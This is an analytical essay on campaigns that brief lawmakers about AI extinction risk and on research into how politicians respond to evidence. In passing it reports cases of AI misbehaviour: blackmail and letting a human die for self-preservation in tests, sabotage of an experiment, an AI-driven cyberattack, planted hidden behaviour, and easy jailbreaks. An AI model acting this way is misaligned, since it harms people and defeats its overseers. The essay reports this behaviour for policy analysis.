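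By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers ControlAI had met supported its campaign. A year later, lgonza and a co-writer from Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI, published fuller figures. On 5 May 2026 the campaign had 125 signatories, 93 at Westminster (split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords) and 32 in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, including one with the prime minister's office, and about three of its staff worked on the British campaign. About 48.5% of the lawmakers who did not support the campaign before their meeting later supported it.

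The rise from a third to almost a half does not prove that the briefings became more persuasive. The 48.5% excludes people who had signed before their meeting, and it is unclear from the earlier account whether the one-in-three figure does too. Lawmakers who met ControlAI in spring 2025 also had another year to decide whether to sign. By then they could see dozens of colleagues on the list, and they had read about models that blackmail people.

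The figures also suggest that many signatures came from outside the briefings. If each of 160 meetings had been with one lawmaker who had not yet signed, a rate of 48.5% would have produced:

0.485 × 160 ≈ 78 signatures

That leaves about 47 of the 125, or more than a third. The number could be smaller, because some meetings may have included several lawmakers. But lgonza confirms that some people signed by email without meeting anyone, and estimates that perhaps five to ten signed because of messages from constituents. A lawmaker who signs because a trusted colleague has signed may have learned very little about AI.

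Some signatories have done more than add their names to a list. By lgonza's count, the briefings led to 20 public statements on extinction risk, two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026, and an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems shut down in an emergency. In February, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath argued at length for an international pause in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. His argument, like the briefings, starts with who is worried. He cites warnings from the head of Anthropic, the director general of MI5 and the government's AI Security Institute.

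### Canada, Germany and the United States

ControlAI has reached a larger share of parliament in Canada than anywhere else. Samuel Buteau, an AI researcher who runs its work there alone, reported the results as Ishual (2026), in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*. Between July 2025 and November 2026 Buteau personally briefed more than 135 lawmakers, each for at least half an hour. Canada has about 335 MPs and 93 senators, so this is almost a third of the whole parliament:

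135 / (335 + 93) ≈ 32%

More than 40 Canadian parliamentarians, about 9% of the total, publicly support the campaign's Canadian statement. If Buteau had briefed all of these supporters, three in ten of those briefed would have signed. That is lower than the British rate, but the Canadian statement asks for much more and became public only in June 2026. According to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*, it calls on Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime that would prohibit superintelligence. The Canadian supporters are among the few legislators anywhere who have signed a specific demand for a binding agreement on advanced AI.

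ControlAI has also testified before two committees of the Canadian Senate and two of the House of Commons. According to the transcript of one House hearing, a Mr. Leahy urged Canada to prevent the development of superintelligence on its soil, and the next witness introduced himself as a co-founder of ControlAI.

Much less is public about Germany, where ControlAI also has one member of staff. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) gives a combined figure for Germany and Canada, which rose from about 50 lawmakers briefed to more than 100 in the first months of 2026. Canada probably accounts for most of the increase, since Buteau briefed 34 lawmakers in February alone.

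lgonza reports that in the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress (3% of its 535 voting members) and the staff of more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months. ControlAI has also helped Americans send more than 195,000 messages asking their representatives to ban superintelligence. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* reports that more than 400 lawmakers have been briefed across the four countries, but gives numbers of supporters only for Britain and Canada.

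Neither Britain nor Canada leads the race to build the most capable models, so their legislators can call for limits without giving up much. A high rate of signing there supports the view that ignorance, rather than conflicting interests, had kept them quiet. It doesn't show that American legislators, whose constituents own and staff the leading companies, would respond in the same way to the same facts.

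### Congressional staff in 2023

*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, is an older American account from outside ControlAI. It is a dialogue in which hath questions Orpheus, the pseudonym of an AI policy researcher who held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023. Orpheus was working on projects at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, which approved the trip but had not asked for it.

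Orpheus expected staffers to ridicule its concerns but found them curious. The typical staffer thought AI was important, had about a hundred other priorities and was glad to meet someone who would answer basic questions, such as what a large language model is. Many had no fixed view of extinction risk, and some were already worried, but few intended to do anything about it. About a tenth of the offices planned to introduce AI legislation or play a central part in someone else's. Orpheus met around four staffers who cared a great deal about extinction risk and were well placed to move a bill forward.

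Concern about AI risk did not always lead to action. Staffers would agree that AI might endanger everyone, then say they were glad somebody else was working on it. A legislator in one of ControlAI's British meetings complained that one can go home very aware of a problem and still not know what to do about it. A better explanation of the danger would not have helped either of them much. Congressional staff wanted draft legislation, and Orpheus regretted not bringing any.

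Both writers report that lawmakers and their staff knew little, were willing to listen and were too polite to say when a meeting had wasted their time. Both therefore looked for signs of interest that required some effort from the lawmaker, such as an introduction to a colleague. The two accounts are not fully independent, because both writers wanted lawmakers to worry more about AI, and Orpheus helped to draft the 2023 statement that ControlAI now uses to open its briefings.

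The 2023 meetings are an outdated guide to Congress today. Orpheus mostly met junior and mid-level aides, rarely made loss of control the main subject, and could not have mentioned any of the three cases, because none had happened yet. Orpheus also wondered how long Congress would remain so undecided. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reported that by September 2026, dozens of lawmakers were promoting proposals to regulate AI models, after a departing Anthropic researcher's warning went viral.

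That episode also makes it harder to judge what briefings achieve. One resignation moved more members of Congress in a week than ControlAI had met in nine months. Earlier briefings may have prepared some of them to take the warning seriously, but nobody has checked whether the offices ControlAI visited reacted differently from the rest. lgonza concedes that some British parliamentarians might have reached the same views without a briefing.

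### What the British numbers can support

The 93 signatories at Westminster are a small minority. About 46 of them are MPs, which is 7% of the 650 members of the Commons. The size of the Lords changes as members die, retire and join, but it has been between roughly 700 and 850 in recent years. That gives Westminster 1,350 to 1,500 members in all, and the signatories make up between:

93 / 1,500 ≈ 6.2% and 93 / 1,350 ≈ 6.9%

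Lgonza gives a higher figure, 8.9% of all parliamentarians. If 125 signatories are 8.9% of the total, the total is about 1,400, which is the size of Westminster alone. The calculation therefore seems to count the 32 signatories from devolved legislatures but not the seats in those legislatures. Adding the 279 seats they had at the time lowers the share to between 7.0 and 7.7%.

It is tempting to project the 48.5% onto everyone else. If ControlAI could brief all 650 MPs and persuade them at that rate, 315 would sign, just 11 short of a majority. The trouble is that the people who accept a meeting on AI risk differ from those who ignore the invitation. Suppose that a tenth of MPs had accepted. If the other nine-tenths would sign at a rate of 10%, briefing the whole House would win over:

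0.1 × 48.5% + 0.9 × 10% ≈ 14%

If 40% of the lawmakers who have not been briefed would sign, the overall rate would be 41%. That overall rate depends almost entirely on how many of the unbriefed lawmakers would sign, which nobody has measured. There is some reason to think the share isn't very low, since García Martínez found that many parliamentarians who had not replied were just busy and agreed to meet after several reminders. Canada offers a better test, because a campaign there has already briefed a third of parliament and must have reached well beyond the enthusiasts.

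Even a perfect conversion rate would show that lawmakers were willing to sign, but not what they knew about AI risk. ControlAI does not test lawmakers before or after a briefing. Some signatories could probably explain how a model comes to deceive its developers, and others may remember only that the list of worried people included Bill Gates.

### The comparison with other campaigns

To judge whether 125 signatures in 16 months is impressive, lgonza and the co-writer compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. They concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient, and that funding it further would be among the best uses of money for anyone worried about extinction from superintelligence. They declared a conflict of interest, since some of ControlAI's staff founded Torchbearer Community and some still belong to it. ControlAI also commented on the draft and supplied much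 of the data.

The table shows the three campaigns most useful for comparison. The yearly rates are simple averages, and the last column counts only MPs.

| Campaign | What lawmakers supported | Lawmakers | Per year | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI (from 2024) | Regulation of the most powerful AI | 125 | 94 | 35 |
| People's Pledge (2011) | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | 87 | 87 |
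| Zero Hour (from 2020) | A climate and nature bill | 246 | 45 | 35 |
| The Big Ask (2005) | A binding climate law | 412 | 118 | 118 |

ControlAI's lead over Zero Hour comes entirely from peers and members of the devolved legislatures. The two campaigns recruited MPs at the same pace, and the People's Pledge recruited them more than twice as fast. The claim about efficiency is also weak, because it depends on how many parliamentary staff Zero Hour had. ControlAI gained about 31 lawmakers a year for each of its three parliamentary staff. Zero Hour had one or two by lgonza's estimate, which puts its rate between 22 and 45.

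ControlAI had the harder subject. When Zero Hour began, Parliament had already passed a climate law and declared a climate emergency. The People's Pledge had experienced Labour insiders, a sympathetic press and 61% public support for a referendum, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. ControlAI started with no parliamentary contacts and a danger that most lawmakers had never heard of. Matching Zero Hour's pace among MPs from that start is a respectable result, and it weakens the idea that politicians will not listen to talk of extinction. But this comparison only counts signatures, and two of the other campaigns achieved far more. The Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act of 2008, and the People's Pledge contributed to the referendum that took Britain out of the EU.

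### Industry meetings with ministers

While ControlAI was briefing backbenchers, AI companies were meeting ministers. Using official disclosures for the last quarter of 2024 and all of 2025, lgonza and their co-writer counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and about one with ControlAI. The science and technology department held 314 of the industry meetings, about five a week. Industry voices there outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings with the department, more than the 28 for all non-industry voices combined.

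They warn that this is not a like-for-like comparison, because it sets companies' access to ministers against a campaign that mostly targets ordinary MPs and peers. Nobody discloses MPs' own meetings, so the comparison leaves out the companies' contacts in Parliament. Meeting businesses is also part of a minister's job and does not prove undue influence. A count of meetings also doesn't show what people discussed. A minister learns nothing about misaligned agents from talking to a company about a new data centre, but may learn more from Anthropic about Mythos Preview than any campaigner could tell them.

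The imbalance still matters for international agreements, because ministers and their officials negotiate Britain's treaties, not backbenchers. ControlAI's method reaches the people who are easiest to meet, and they can put pressure on a government, but the government can refuse. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on superintelligence. The government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

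### Briefing and lobbying

A sceptic could call these briefings lobbying. ControlAI wants a particular policy, chooses the facts a lawmaker hears, and finishes by asking for public support. It also drafted the bill that those 70 parliamentarians wanted Burnham to support, which came from the Labour MP Alex Sobel, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). In the US, its founder has shared another draft bill with congressional offices of both parties, according to Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*.

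ControlAI's defenders don't need to deny any of this, and lgonza's own table includes the line "ControlAI lobbies directly". Their better reply is that lobbying is a normal way for legislators to learn about a subject, and that the other side does far more of it. Several people told García Martínez that technology companies often lobbied them about AI's benefits and that they found it refreshing to hear about the risks. ControlAI also states its aim openly, and lawmakers can check the statements and studies it shows them.

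That is a good defence of ControlAI's right to brief lawmakers, but a weaker reason to treat the briefings as evidence of what lawmakers know, because a person who has heard 45 minutes from one side may be persuaded without being well informed. British parliamentarians do hear from others. CMS's *Yan LeCun in conversation with the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a January session with one of the best-known scientific critics of the extinction warnings. *What Evidence Week Taught Us About Engaging with Parliament* (Wymes, 2026) recounts how an Oxford group at an event for researchers that year had under five minutes to brief each audience, and used the time to discuss Britain's access to advanced AI. Parliament also has its own Office of Science and Technology, which could explain the Hugging Face attack to the same MPs without asking them to sign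 anything.

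## Experiments on whether information changes politicians' minds

Nearly half of the unconvinced British lawmakers who met ControlAI later supported its campaign, but lawmakers who accept a meeting about AI risk may already have been more open to the idea. In a randomised experiment, researchers deal with this problem by choosing at random which politicians get the information. Worried, busy and hostile politicians are then spread about evenly between those who get it and those who don't. If the two groups go on to behave differently, the information is the likely cause.

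Researchers cannot require legislators to attend, so they choose whom to invite by lottery. They then compare everyone they invited, including those who did not attend, with everyone they did not invite. If they looked only at those who attended, they would again be comparing the more interested legislators with the rest.

An experiment like this needs a lot of politicians. Suppose that 10% of legislators would sign a statement on AI without a briefing and 20% would sign after one. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs roughly:

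(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 0.1² ≈ 196 legislators in each group

That assumes everyone invited attends. If only 38% did, the signing rate among all those invited would be 13.8%, and each group would need about 1,130 people. Westminster and the devolved legislatures don't have that many members combined. Researchers have therefore mostly studied state legislators, mayors, councillors and officials, and anyone who wants to know about ministers or treaty negotiators has to extrapolate from those studies.

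### Getting a legislator's attention

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes a large experiment about AI itself. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. They randomly assigned each legislator one of six versions of the email, which invited them to a webinar that December.

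Some emails told a story, such as the growing competition between the US and China, or the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition. Others offered expert information about AI with a fact sheet. Legislators in the control group got only some background on the think tank and a link to its website. The researchers also varied the subject, so some emails dealt with economics and geopolitics and others with social and ethical effects.

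A legislator counted as engaged if he or she clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Stories raised engagement by 30% compared with the control email, and expert information raised it by about as much. The 30% is a relative increase, so if 10% of the control group had engaged, 13% of those who got a story would have. Legislators in both parties were as interested in ethical subjects as in economic ones. Legislators engaged much more if their legislature had more staff and longer sessions, and so did those in states that had not yet passed a law on AI.

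Schiff and Schiff call stories "at least as persuasive as expert information", but they measured engagement, which doesn't establish persuasion. A legislator can click on a story and disagree with it, and the click may have come from an aide who manages the inbox. Engagement also doesn't show whether the legislator could explain the Williams case a week later or voted differently because of it.

Still, the Williams arrest is a risk example, so the experiment gives some support to campaigners' use of concrete cases. It gives the same support to people with the opposite aim, because a legislator who becomes interested in AI through a story about competition with China may well want to speed up its development, and would be unlikely to support an agreement that limits it. The emails also went out a year before ChatGPT, when a message about AI had fewer rivals for attention.

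Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found that stories can weaken state legislators' support for early childcare policies, even though advocates generally regard stories as essential. A briefer therefore can't assume that a vivid case that attracts attention will also win support for a particular law.

Adam Zelizer, a political scientist, ran an experiment much more like a ControlAI briefing. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, Zelizer described working for a caucus in a Southern state legislature and briefing about 75 legislators in person on real bills. Zelizer prepared briefings on 16 bills and gave out the information at random to see how it changed the positions legislators took. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018), the dissertation that includes this work, also studied how legislators learn from each other. According to the Niskanen Center's summary,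 lawmakers take cues from their best-informed colleagues and change their minds when those colleagues do.

If that holds for AI, a campaign could influence a parliament by briefing a few respected members well, though most of the members who then support it might know little about the subject. Influence between colleagues also makes briefings harder to evaluate, because members of the control group can hear the argument from those who were briefed. The legislators' own caucus had sent Zelizer's briefer, an advantage that an outside campaign lacks.

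### Acting on the information

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) tested whether elected leaders changed what their governments did, which takes more commitment than a click or a kind word at the end of a meeting. At a 2016 convention for mayors held by Brazil's national confederation of municipalities, the researchers invited 881 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session and did not invite 937 others. A presenter described studies showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, and gave the mayors a printed summary.

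About 38% of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers surveyed municipal officials and found that 32% of the towns in the control group were sending such letters. Attending the session had raised the probability by 10 percentage points, or about a third. Averaged over all the invited mayors, including those who stayed away, the gain was smaller:

0.379 × 10 ≈ 3.8 percentage points

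That is about 33 extra towns out of 881, from a single session of less than an hour. Mayors who could not stand for re-election were as likely to adopt the letters as those who could. The mayors' tax officials also changed their beliefs.

Hjort and colleagues considered other explanations. The session might only have reminded mayors that tax collection mattered, but then they should also have adopted other tax policies, and their use of financial incentives for paying did not increase. Some mayors may have first heard of reminder letters at the session, although a third of the control group already used them. The researchers could not rule out that a recommendation without evidence would have worked just as well. Lawmakers briefed on AI may likewise be responding to the evidence or just to a confident visitor with a clear request.

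This is the best experimental evidence for the view that ignorance is the main obstacle. Some mayors who had the power to act failed to because they lacked information, and they acted once they had it. But a reminder letter is about as easy as a policy can be, because it is cheap, the mayor can order it without anyone's approval, and it works whether or not the next town does the same. A national rule that AI companies must report escapes from tests would share some of those features, but a treaty limiting advanced AI would share almost none, because it would restrict the leading countries most and do little for any of them if the others cheated. The Brazilian result therefore suggests that briefings would produce domestic rules well before they produced treaties.

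The messenger may also have mattered. The mayors heard the findings at an event run by their own confederation, and Hjort and colleagues warn that think tanks or the media might get a different reception.

### How officials weigh a finding

In a separate experiment with 764 Brazilian municipal officials, mostly mayors, Hjort and colleagues asked each participant to guess how much an early-childhood programme would raise test scores. They then offered the results of one study, and officials were willing to give up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to see those results. Those who saw the results moved their estimates towards the study's finding, and moved further when the study was large, though about a quarter did not change their estimates.

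*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) looked more closely at how much people should change their beliefs in response to new information. Its 400 participants came mainly from workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Only about a fifth were policymakers, namely programme officers, evaluation specialists and mid-level ministry staff. These officials matter here because they write the briefings that ministers read.

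The researchers compared participants with an ideal reasoner who follows Bayes' rule:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

k = variance of the old belief / (variance of the old belief + variance of the study result)

Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 2 points, with a standard deviation of 1, and a study finds 4 points. If the study's standard error is 1, k is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5 and the official should now expect 3 points. If the study is less precise, with a standard error of 2, k is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2 and the official should expect only 2.4 points.

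Participants paid too little attention to that difference. They also gave more weight to results that beat their expectations than to equally large disappointments. Together, these errors could lead them to expect an effect almost 10% larger than the ideal reasoner would, with a range of uncertainty 31% too narrow. The policymakers were no more biased than the researchers in how they handled new evidence, but they started out more optimistic and more certain, although they knew less about the programmes.

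An official who reads AI test results this way will be too confident in those from small samples. In the simulated laboratory described earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, or 55%, but with so few runs the 95% confidence interval is about 33% to 77%. Vivalt and Coville found that people took better account of precision when they saw the sample size instead of an equivalent confidence interval, so someone briefing an official would do better to say "11 of 20" than "55%, plus or minus 22 points".

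Sample size can also mislead. Officials who trust large samples, as the Brazilian mayors did, might believe the 96% figure from the blackmail simulation because it comes from 100 runs. Even 10,000 runs would not make the figure a better guide to behaviour outside that scenario.

The preference for good news is harder to apply to AI. For an official who runs a school programme, good news means that the programme works. A minister counting on AI for economic growth might be just as quick to accept that newer Claude models no longer blackmail anyone in the test, and slower to accept that the test may not predict their behaviour elsewhere. This is a guess, because Vivalt and Coville did not study dangers.

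### Unwelcome evidence

Danish politicians have long argued over whether public or private organisations should provide local services. Researchers used that dispute to study how politicians respond to evidence that contradicts their views. In November 2014 they invited all 2,445 of Denmark's city councillors to take a survey, and 954 did.

Councillors first answered survey questions about their views on public and private services. Later they saw invented figures on parents' satisfaction with two schools, or citizens' satisfaction with two road-maintenance suppliers, and were asked which did better, a question with only one right answer. In the school version, 84% of parents were satisfied with one school and 75% with the other, but councillors had to work out these percentages from raw numbers.

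When the researchers labelled the suppliers A and B, about three-quarters of the councillors answered correctly, and their politics made no difference. When they labelled the suppliers "public" and "private", between 84% and 98% of the councillors whose views the figures supported most strongly answered correctly, compared with only 38% to 61% of those whose views the figures contradicted most strongly. A survey of 1,006 ordinary Danes found a similar bias, so politicians' experience of reading evidence in their work did not seem to protect them from it.

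Giving councillors more evidence did not help either. In another version, they saw one, three or five sets of figures on rehabilitation centres, all favouring the same centre. Where the private centre did better, the gap in correct answers between councillors who liked that result and those who did not grew from 28 to 50 percentage points. This was mostly because those who liked the result got better at identifying it, while the others did about as well as before. The effect was weaker where the public centre did better, so it is safer to conclude that extra evidence failed to close the gap than that it widened it.

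Christensen and Moynihan, in *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, found that politicians who had to justify their evaluations relied more on their existing attitudes and less on the information they were given, which made mistakes more likely. A private briefing may therefore be a better place to introduce a new risk example than a televised committee hearing, where every member has to defend a position.

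These findings are discouraging for anyone trying to win over a legislator who already opposes AI regulation. Adding the Hugging Face attack and Mythos Preview to the blackmail simulation gives that legislator three cases to explain away. But many legislators have no settled view. The congressional staffers whom Orpheus met in 2023 often had no fixed opinion on extinction risk, and Schiff and Schiff found interest in both parties. This may also be why the Brazilian officials showed little sign of clinging to their old beliefs, since few had built a career on a position about early-childhood programmes. For such people, an AI incident is still more like "supplier A" than "private school", because they have no position on it to defend.

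Early American AI policymaking looked bipartisan, but that may not last. *How new issues become polarized* (corresponding author Daniel Schiff) examines whether it will, using a survey of 129 state legislators and debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. In the Ohio poll described earlier, the parties were already far apart on federal regulation. Once legislators see AI incidents as arguments for one party's bill, they will probably read them the way the Danish councillors read school statistics. In international talks, the words "American company" could have the same effect on a delegate.

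Briefing legislators early therefore looks more promising than briefing them thoroughly later. This is also worrying, because whoever reaches an undecided legislator first may have an advantage that later evidence cannot easily undo, even if their own evidence is bad.

### Crisis exercises and demonstrations

Some organisations have had officials play through a simulated AI crisis as well as telling them about the dangers. Participants have to use what they learn, which should make more of an impression than a slide presentation. In the exercises below, organisers recorded what participants said and decided during play, but did not compare them with similar officials who had not taken part.

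The research organisation RAND has run several such exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour scenario in which participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council. They first heard of a huge cyberattack from an unknown source. A week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it and were spreading through computer systems around the world.

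Participants wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system, and some of those responses were incompatible. They therefore considered it very important to find out quickly who was responsible. The real attack on Hugging Face suggests how hard that would be. Even with records that no government had, OpenAI needed four days after the disclosure to trace the intrusion to its own models. If the victim had been a bank or a power company in another country, a government could have blamed the wrong state in that time.

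Participants also concluded that the US government lacked the technical staff, secure backup systems and response plans it would need. A later *Infinite Potential* report (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises on an AI-designed virus, with 119 senior officials, analysts and specialists. Their top request was better surveillance for biological threats. Officials in both sets of exercises mostly asked for ways to protect their own country, understandably, since the organisers had cast them as advisers to the American president.

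*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in each of which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed and funded the company that made it. To act against the company, ministers would have to admit their own mistake and damage a national asset. They also could not reliably judge the model's risks without asking the company.

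In the second half, a rival released an equally capable model that anyone could download, so pressure on the first company no longer solved the problem. Participants saw that they needed other countries' help but found international negotiation too slow to provide it in a crisis. They also debated whether to share intelligence about the threat only with trusted allies or with potential adversaries too. Some of their difficulties came from missing information. They spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis at all, and their agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed critical infrastructure was. But better information would not have removed the state's stake in the company or produced arrangements with other governments, so the exercise gives some support to both ignorance and conflicting interests as explanations.

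*Intelligence Rising*, a game about a race to build advanced AI, deals more directly with conflicting interests. Teams play governments and technology companies, choose their moves at the same time and can keep some of them secret. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects the impressions of three facilitators who had run 43 games between 2020 and 2024. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to cooperate, but players usually ended up racing. Company teams stressed safety to governments and often neglected it in private, and deception was common even after teams had agreed to slow down.

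At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and in at least 25 games they were the majority. The rules give each team its own conditions for winning, along with ways for everyone to lose, so some of the racing comes from the game's design. This makes the games weaker evidence that informed people race anyway. The facilitators had also helped create the game, and they decided on the spot what happened when players tried something unexpected. They filled in a record of events for only 17 games.

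The game also cannot show how officials in particular would behave. The paper lists AI companies, insurers, think tanks and students among the players, but no government group. According to the paper, a separate evaluation of the game's effect on players will follow.

Organisers could measure that effect without much extra work. RAND's format suits an experiment because it takes two hours and needs no preparation. Organisers could randomly assign some groups to learn that AI agents caused the cyberattack and others to hear that a foreign state did. They could ask each participant privately, before and after, whether they would support an agreement with China on AI incidents. Interviewing participants again a year later would show whether any change had lasted.

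The same method would work for testing live demonstrations. At the Kuala Lumpur conference, parliamentarians tried to talk an AI model out of its safeguards and found it easy. A future organiser could randomly assign half the participants to try this and half to hear a talk about it, then ask both groups what the exercise proved. If the group that tried it gave better answers, that would justify giving ministers live demonstrations.

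## What legislators say and do after learning of AI incidents

Researchers can study what members of the US Congress do after a real cyberattack, although they can't choose at random which members hear about it. Members question witnesses in public, publish letters to companies and introduce bills on known dates. This record shows which AI incidents legislators cite and what they want done. It is less reliable evidence of what they understand, because aides draft many of the letters and a member who says nothing may work on other subjects.

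### Two counts of congressional statements

In January 2026 a blogger had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, search the web for each US Congress member's public statements about AI. Another model, GPT-4o, then scored how seriously each member took artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that equals or exceeds human abilities), how much they worried about a threat to humanity, and how much they focused on China. Claude found nothing substantial from 151 members, more than a quarter of the total. Only about 20 members, roughly 4%, seemed to take AGI seriously.

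Those members came from the left and the right, though the ones most worried about humanity's survival were mostly Democrats. Members of both parties usually brought up China when they spoke about AI. Of the 21 members the blogger listed by name, seven worried mainly or only about losing a race to China. These seven expected AI to become very powerful and concluded that America should develop it first.

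The blogger called the results subjective and noisy, and warned that politicians often change their positions. The blogger checked Claude's quotations and found them mostly accurate. The scores are harder to trust, because they are one model's judgement of another model's search results. The count also measured attitudes rather than knowledge. None of the quotations chosen for the 21 members mentions a documented case of an AI system misbehaving. The list omits Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican who had questioned Anthropic about the blackmail simulation at a public hearing the previous summer.

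A few months later, a reporter at the news site NOTUS did something similar by hand, collecting members' statements and bills and classifying the members as critical of AI, positive or mixed. The reporter found enough material to classify only 256 members, fewer than half of Congress (the party totals add up to 255). Among those classified, nearly 70% of Republicans were positive and nearly 60% of Democrats were critical. Fewer than 15% in either party held the opposite view.

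The reporter then emailed every member to check the labels, and worried Democratic press officers began to call. About a dozen Democrats moved out of the "critical" group as a result. Had they stayed, the critical share of the 134 Democrats would have been:

(0.6 × 134 + 12) / 134 ≈ 69%

So about nine points of the result depended on how offices wanted their members to look. Only one Republican office asked for a change, and it wanted to make clear that its member was very positive about AI.

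The two counts are compatible. A member's party only weakly predicts whether they expect very powerful AI, but strongly predicts whether they want the government to restrain it. The survey of local officials found roughly the same pattern. Neither count measured whether members could name an incident, and hearings and letters are better evidence of that.

### The blackmail simulation reaches a hearing

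Dunn asked his questions on 25 June 2025, the week after Anthropic published its full experiment, at a hearing of a House committee that studies competition with China. The hearing's subtitle was "Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The official transcript, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), lists 16 members as present, and two of them brought up the experiment.

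Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, opened by playing a clip that he said came from the film *The Matrix*, in which the last humans fight a rogue AI army. Later he questioned Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, about a lethal version of the experiment. He asked whether "Alex", given the chance to let "Kyle" die, had chosen to save itself and essentially kill the human. Clark said the company puts its models into extreme, unusual scenarios. Pressed for a yes or no, he said that was correct.

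A member who heard only that exchange would not have learned that the researchers had designed the test to force a choice between harm and failure. Clark was more careful in his opening statement, where he described the company in the test as fictional and the situation as extreme, and said that nobody had yet seen such behaviour in the real world.

Dunn had clearly learned more than the headline. He stressed that it was an experiment and had noticed that the model used the damaging information without checking whether it was true, though he was unsure whether the model was ChatGPT or Claude. He asked Clark whether he should be worried. Clark said no, because American companies do this research and publish it, and added that nobody would hear about the same behaviour in a Chinese model. Dunn then asked whether Chinese AI could behave well for six months and then change. Clark said that developers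 can plant such hidden behaviour in a model and that it is very hard to find. Dunn replied that he was "not sure" he felt "a lot better".

Other members also turned quickly from the danger of AI to competition with the rival. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues. A few sentences later he concluded that "We have got to win". He then asked about the risks of putting data centres abroad and whether too much attention to safety would slow America down. Clark encouraged this reasoning to some extent when he told Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, that nobody would want a system to design its own successor if it occasionally tried blackmail, and that America would lose the race unless it dealt with such problems.

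Two members came close to discussing international agreements. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted something like the Geneva Conventions to limit the most extreme uses of AI. Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst, answered that the world was very far from that. Moran asked for a "red line" that America could not allow China to cross, and another witness, Mark Beall, proposed drawing it at AI that can build its own successors. Both members mainly wanted to restrain China, and Moulton said he was much less concerned about whether Americans would follow the rules. China would have little reason to sign an agreement on those terms.

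Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, came closer to describing a shared danger when she asked whether any country that lost control of its AI, including the United States, could create a problem for the whole world. Her time ran out before anyone could answer.

The hearing impressed people who follow AI policy. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* described a level of awareness that would have been unthinkable a few months before. Thezvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions* was more critical, praising some of the questions but finding that most of the talk was about beating China. Both judgements seem fair. Several members asked good questions about losing control of AI, but the bill that Krishnamoorthi and the Republican chairman introduced that day would ban federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian models. Krishnamoorthi was still working on a second bill, about AGI safety. That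 week Congress was also considering a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the Senate later rejected by a huge margin.

### Cyberattacks and Mythos Preview

Congress found cyber cases easier to handle. In December 2025, Senators Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, wrote to the national cyber director, the White House official who coordinates the country's cyber defences. They cited Anthropic's report that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its AI to attack 30 organisations, largely without human help (Office of Senator Hassan, 2025). The senators could act without settling what AI might become, because they had a crime, a culprit and an official whose job covered it.

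Nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a House subcommittee held a roundtable with company executives and academics. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report reproduced by Representative Min's office, describes many members as openly worried about the model. One member also asked about fake pornography, and another about AI's use of energy. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that an AI system might stop American forces from killing because it had reached a moral conclusion of its own. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel thought the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, didn't think AI would kill everyone, but wanted the government to fund more safety research.

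The letters that followed were much more specific. On 13 May, 35 House members from both parties wrote to the national cyber director about Mythos. In the letter, published by Representative Latta's office (2026), they noted that more than 99% of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had found were still unpatched when it announced the model. They also wrote that general-purpose models that improve at coding may improve at biology or AI research too, so agencies need a way to spot sudden jumps in ability.

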